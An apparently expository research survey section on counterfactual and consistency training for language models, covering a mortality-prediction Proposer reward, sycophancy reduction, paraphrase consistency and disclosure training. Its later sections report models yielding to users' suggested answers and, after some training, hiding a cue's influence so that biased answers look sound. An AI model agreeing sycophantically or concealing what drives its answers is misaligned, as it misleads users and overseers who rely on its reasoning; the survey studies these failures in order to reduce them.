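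Crome and REFORM have not been compared directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method somewhere between them. It uses edited answers to identify features that a reward model overrates, such as redundant elaboration and polished language, and then trains on examples that target those features. The method improved three reward models on two tests of such biases.

### Why rewarding every changed answer failed

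Edits can also challenge a conclusion a model has already reached. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CF-Evolve, a system in which one model, the Solver, reads the first 24 hours of a patient's hospital record and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. A second model, the Proposer, writes a hypothetical change to the case, such as hiding a test result, suggesting another cause for a finding, or removing a treatment. A third, the Verifier, checks the proposal against medical literature. The Solver then reads a note about the change and reconsiders its prediction for the original case.

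In one case, the Solver put the risk of death at 85% because of severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The note raised the possibility that the acidosis came from a reversible metabolic problem instead of continuing shock. The Solver lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived.

In the earlier sections, an edit changed the correct answer, and the model had to change its answer to match. Here, the question is still about the original patient, whose outcome is fixed, so a changed answer is an improvement only if the first answer was wrong.

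Han and colleagues first tried rewarding the Proposer whenever the Solver changed its prediction. For yes/no predictions, this rewards both corrections and new errors, but accuracy rises only if corrections outnumber new errors. If notes correct 30 predictions out of 100 and make another 30 wrong, the Proposer earns 60 rewards and accuracy stays the same. The researchers report that the two kinds of change canceled out in their early attempt, though they give no counts. With multiple-choice questions, the Proposer would also earn a reward when the Solver moved from one wrong option to another.

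The original reward treats two changes from the pilot as equally good, though one corrected a prediction and the other made an accurate one wrong. Both patients survived, and both notes described a hypothetical, higher diastolic blood pressure. The predicted risk of death fell from 64% to 15% for the first patient and rose from 3% to 59% for the second.

The replacement uses the known outcomes of the training patients:

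| First prediction | Prediction after the note | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Right | Wrong | −4 |

The reward is twice these points, plus the change in the log probability of the true outcome (limited to between −2 and 2) and small terms for format. Before the format terms, the first pilot patient would receive a reward of about 6.9 and the second about −8.9. Compared with leaving the answer unchanged, a correction adds 4 points and a new error subtracts 4.75, so the Proposer gains from a risky note only if it is clearly more likely to help than to harm.

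Before this stage, the Proposer trained on 3,000 written examples, some of which taught it to leave a sound prediction alone or to propose nothing. Han and colleagues also describe a version of the reward that includes the Verifier's judgement, but they gave that judgement no weight in the run they report.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed deaths

The researchers tested CF-Evolve on 10,471 patients, using Qwen2.5-7B as the Solver. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. F₁ here measures how well it identifies deaths:

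| System | Accuracy | AUROC | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 58.4% | 0.700 | 0.31 |
| With Proposer trained on examples | 73.7% | 0.754 | 0.37 |
| With Proposer after reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 0.755 | 0.37 |
| Solver fine-tuned directly, no Proposer | 87.9% | 0.758 | 0.12 |

The written examples produced nearly all the improvement in AUROC. Reinforcement learning added ten points of accuracy but hardly changed how well the system ranked patients by risk, so it mostly made the Solver more likely to predict survival. The accuracy and F₁ scores together imply that the Solver raised about 1,400 fewer false alarms after reinforcement learning but missed about 325 more deaths. They also imply that between 9% and 13% of the patients died, so always predicting survival would have been at least 87% accurate. The new reward distinguishes corrections from errors, but it treats a missed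 death and a false alarm as the same error.

The gains were larger on DiagnosisArena, a set of multiple-choice diagnosis questions. Qwen's score on 138 test questions rose from 34.8% to 66.7%, with 47 corrections and three new errors. Two other Solvers gained 23 and 31 points. But the Proposer also learned to predict the right option, so its notes may have guided the Solver towards the Proposer's own answer. Fine-tuning the Solvers directly gave higher scores, between 70% and 79%.

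The Proposer needed several hundred training examples before it helped. With 133 or 266, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 34.8%. With 400, the notes corrected 36 answers but made seven correct ones wrong. With 533, they again corrected 36 and made none wrong. Each figure comes from a single run.

Each task and each Solver had its own Proposer, and the researchers did not train a Proposer on one kind of edit and test it on another. They did test whether old notes help with new cases, by storing notes from business questions and giving the Solver the most relevant one for each of 710 new questions. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 57.6%, with 17 corrections and nine new errors, a difference that could be chance. In an audit of all 517 stored notes, 85% contained numerical conclusions specific to the original question and 91% described an edit that had not changed the answer, which may explain why the notes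 helped so little.

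## Training a model to ignore cues that carry no evidence

Some additions to a prompt should not change the answer. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, the facts in the question don't change, but language models often switch to B. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with the user *sycophancy*. The remark is an answer-preserving edit, so training now has the opposite aim of teaching the model to give the same answer to both versions.

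*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own answers as training targets, so the researchers don't need to know the correct answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo first answers a question, writing out its reasoning in half of the training examples. The researchers then add a remark suggesting a randomly chosen option, and fine-tune the model to give its first response to the altered prompt. The random choice matters because a model trained only on wrong suggestions could learn to avoid whatever option the user names.

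Xu and colleagues' toy model, in which the score for yes is *u* + *cv*, helps explain what this training can fix. We can add a term *kw* to the score, where *k* is +1 if the user suggests yes and −1 if they suggest no, and *w* is the weight the model gives to the suggestion. If *u* + *cv* is 1 and *w* is 2, the probability of yes is 73% without a suggestion, 95% when the user suggests yes and 27% when the user suggests no. Training moves the last two figures towards 73%, so *w* falls towards zero. This happens whether the score of 1 comes from the evidence or from the prior, so a model that ignored the evidence before training can still ignore it afterwards.

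### Trained and held-out cues

Chua and colleagues trained only on suggested answers and tested nine kinds of cue on new tasks. For most cues, the table gives the share of questions on which the model chose the wrong option that the cue favoured, minus the share on which it chose that option anyway. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it gives how often the answer changed. The control is the same model fine-tuned on its own answers to unaltered questions:

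| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black square beside a wrong answer, after examples that mark the right one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
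| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of the answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the held-out cues fell by 37%. The control accounts for about a third of each drop. The rest of the drop on held-out cues is real transfer, and some of those cues are quite unlike a user's opinion. The researchers trained on 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. With a single wording, the average effect of the held-out cues fell by only 20%.

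The two weakest results have plausible explanations. One cue is an argument for a wrong answer, which gives the model flawed steps to copy, whereas most of the other cues just point to an option. The other is the order of the answers, which is not a piece of text that the model can learn to skip. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the remaining results.

### Training on outputs or on internal activations

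Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text. They run the original model on the clean prompt and record its activations, *h*₀. They then train the model to reproduce them on the prompt with the cue, by minimising the average of

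‖*h*(prompt with cue) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the text at the end that both prompts share. This method uses no answers at all.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes choose that option by mistake. The last column estimates its score from the original model's accuracy, assuming that its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options:

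| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations | If the user had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models, each removing between a third and just over half of the user's influence. Larger reductions are possible in principle, since Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggestion 86% of the time when the researchers copied the clean activations directly into it as it read the prompt.

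The two methods seem to change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and training on activations hardly reduced the loss on outputs. The experiment doesn't show which trained model ignores a wider range of cues, because the sycophancy test used the same kind of suggestion as the training.

The training targets should come from the model itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3% on ordinary questions before training and 89.1% after training on its own outputs, but only 66.4% after training on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

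### Reworded prompts

Paraphrasing a question should not change a model's answer either, but training GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore suggestions did not make it more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues gave it ten versions of each question and measured the spread of its answers as entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

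Training directly on rewordings works better. The clean version of a prompt with a remark is the same prompt without it, but no single wording of a question is the right one. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model answer each question in 4 to 15 prompt formats and uses the majority answer as the target for all of them. A second loss pulls the model's less confident predictions towards its most confident ones among the formats that gave the majority answer. The method skips a question if fewer than half of the formats agree on an answer.

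Consistency here is the chance that two randomly chosen formats lead to the same answer. If seven of ten formats give A and three give B, it is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 53%. Over 11 datasets, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's consistency by an average of 11.6 points and its average F₁ score by 8.9 points. The majority target alone produced nearly the same gains (11.7 and 8.4 points).

The model also improved on formats and datasets it had not trained on. Hejabi and colleagues held out some formats on four datasets, and F₁ and agreement on those formats generally rose as the model trained on more of the others. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, F₁ rose in 74 of 80 combinations, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.6 points.

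However, this training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F₁ fell from 11.5 to 10.0, because the majority answers were unreliable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, make the general point that this kind of training can reinforce a bad behaviour that is already stable across prompts and suppress one that varies between prompts.

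### Removing a cue's influence or disclosing it

As a side effect, consistency training on outputs discourages the model from mentioning the cue, even when the cue still affects its answer. The target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so the model is trained on responses that never mention it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. The training cue was an argument for a wrong answer. They looked at questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. After training, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these cases, for held-out cues as well as the trained one.

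On GPT OSS 20B, the training also failed to reduce the average influence of the held-out cues, because it made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in its earlier turn, and this cancelled out the gains on other cues. When the researchers added a second cue to the training data, the method did about as well on held-out cues as their alternative, so the narrow training data may have been part of the problem.

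Their alternative, *rate matching*, rewards only the final answer. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. If *p* is the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present and *p*₀ is the share that match it when it is absent, each answer to the prompt with the cue earns

−(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*)

where *T* is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it does not. With *p* = 0.40 and *p*₀ = 0.05, following the cue earns −0.21 and any other answer earns +0.14. The reward vanishes when the two rates match, and it never depends on what the reasoning mentions.

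Rate matching reduced the average influence of held-out cues on both models without making the models mention those cues less, although GPT OSS 20B mentioned the trained cue less often. Some answers in these tests switched by chance, because a model can answer a hard question differently each time. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between rate matching and training on outputs. On Llama, the two methods reduced the influence of held-out cues equally, and only training on outputs made the model mention them less.

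*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method that aims only to make a model disclose a cue's influence. A second model, the simulator, reads a question with a cue, along with the original model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the original model would answer without the cue. Training favours reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. If the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the original model rewrites it to disclose the cue's influence, and the rewritten version becomes a training example.

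In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion but justified "no" by calling the act minor. After training, it still answered "no", but wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it was answering "no" to match the user's view.

Hase and Potts score the simulator by the geometric mean of two shares: the influenced answers that it identifies, and the uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A simulator that never suspected a cue would score zero. The results differ a great deal with the kind of transfer:

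| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Six held-out cues | 35% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | New dataset: science questions | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | New dataset: everyday ethics | 36% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b | New dataset: medical exams | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | Cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |

The last row is surprising because the model had trained on those cues, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It learned the training examples perfectly but improved little on new questions. Training also helped much less when the altered input was a related question written by a language model, raising the simulator's accuracy by about two points. Skill at disclosing cues and skill on these questions did not transfer to each other.

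Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, report broader transfer after training on more varied edits. They searched real conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models also became better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although they had not trained on hints. This shows transfer in predicting the effects of edits, which a model can do without using evidence any better.

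Disclosure and removal therefore solve different problems. Suppose a cue makes 20 of 100 answers worse. If training reduces this to eight but stops the model from mentioning the cue, those eight bad answers look sound. If training leaves all 20 but makes the model admit the cue's influence in 17, the reader has to discard those 17, and the influence on the other three stays hidden. Hase and Potts chose disclosure partly because they take no position on which cues deserve weight. A suggestion from a user who knows the subject can be useful evidence, and a model trained to ignore suggestions will not use it.

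### When a model ignores too much

There is some sign that language models trained to ignore cues that carry no evidence also learn to ignore cues that do. Chua and colleagues tested their model on tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistake, where the mistake is part of the evidence. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Irpan and colleagues also warn that their models may have learned to ignore too much, and say that their tests were not exhaustive.

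The danger is clearer in image classifiers, such as the digit classifiers that kept answering 3 after a few changed pixels had turned the image into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to how this training measures small changes. Suppose a particular 3 becomes a 5 when its pixels change by 0.3, and training requires the same answer for every change of up to 0.4. The model is then trained to answer 3 for changes between 0.3 and 0.4, although the correct answer is 5. A limit of 0.2 would avoid the conflict for this image, but another 3 may need a smaller change to become a 5, so no single limit suits every image. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained this way were easier to fool with edits that changed the correct answer than classifiers without this training.

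Ordinary training can also leave a model insensitive to much of its input. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that they could run backwards. They combined the class scores from one photograph with all the other information from a second, and turned the result back into an image. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first. Their explanation is that once a few features predict the label, the usual loss does not train a network to use the rest.

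The toy model supports training on both kinds of edit, because only the two together favour a high *v* and a *w* of zero. Pairs that differ only in the user's suggestion push *w* to zero but don't constrain *v*. Pairs that differ only in the evidence raise *v* but leave *w* unconstrained. With *u* = 0, *v* = 2 and *w* = 3, a model answers every such pair correctly, but gives yes a probability of 73% when the evidence supports no and the user suggests yes.

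*SALAD* and Crome, through its ties, already combine the two. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) does so for language models and improves robustness to both "fickleness" (changing an answer that should stay the same) and "obstinacy" (keeping an answer that should change).

The pairs also have to include remarks that carry evidence, because a model trained only on remarks that don't could learn to ignore anything a user adds. For example, the model should keep its answer when a user who is guessing says "I think it's B", but change it when the user says "the label on the bottle says B".
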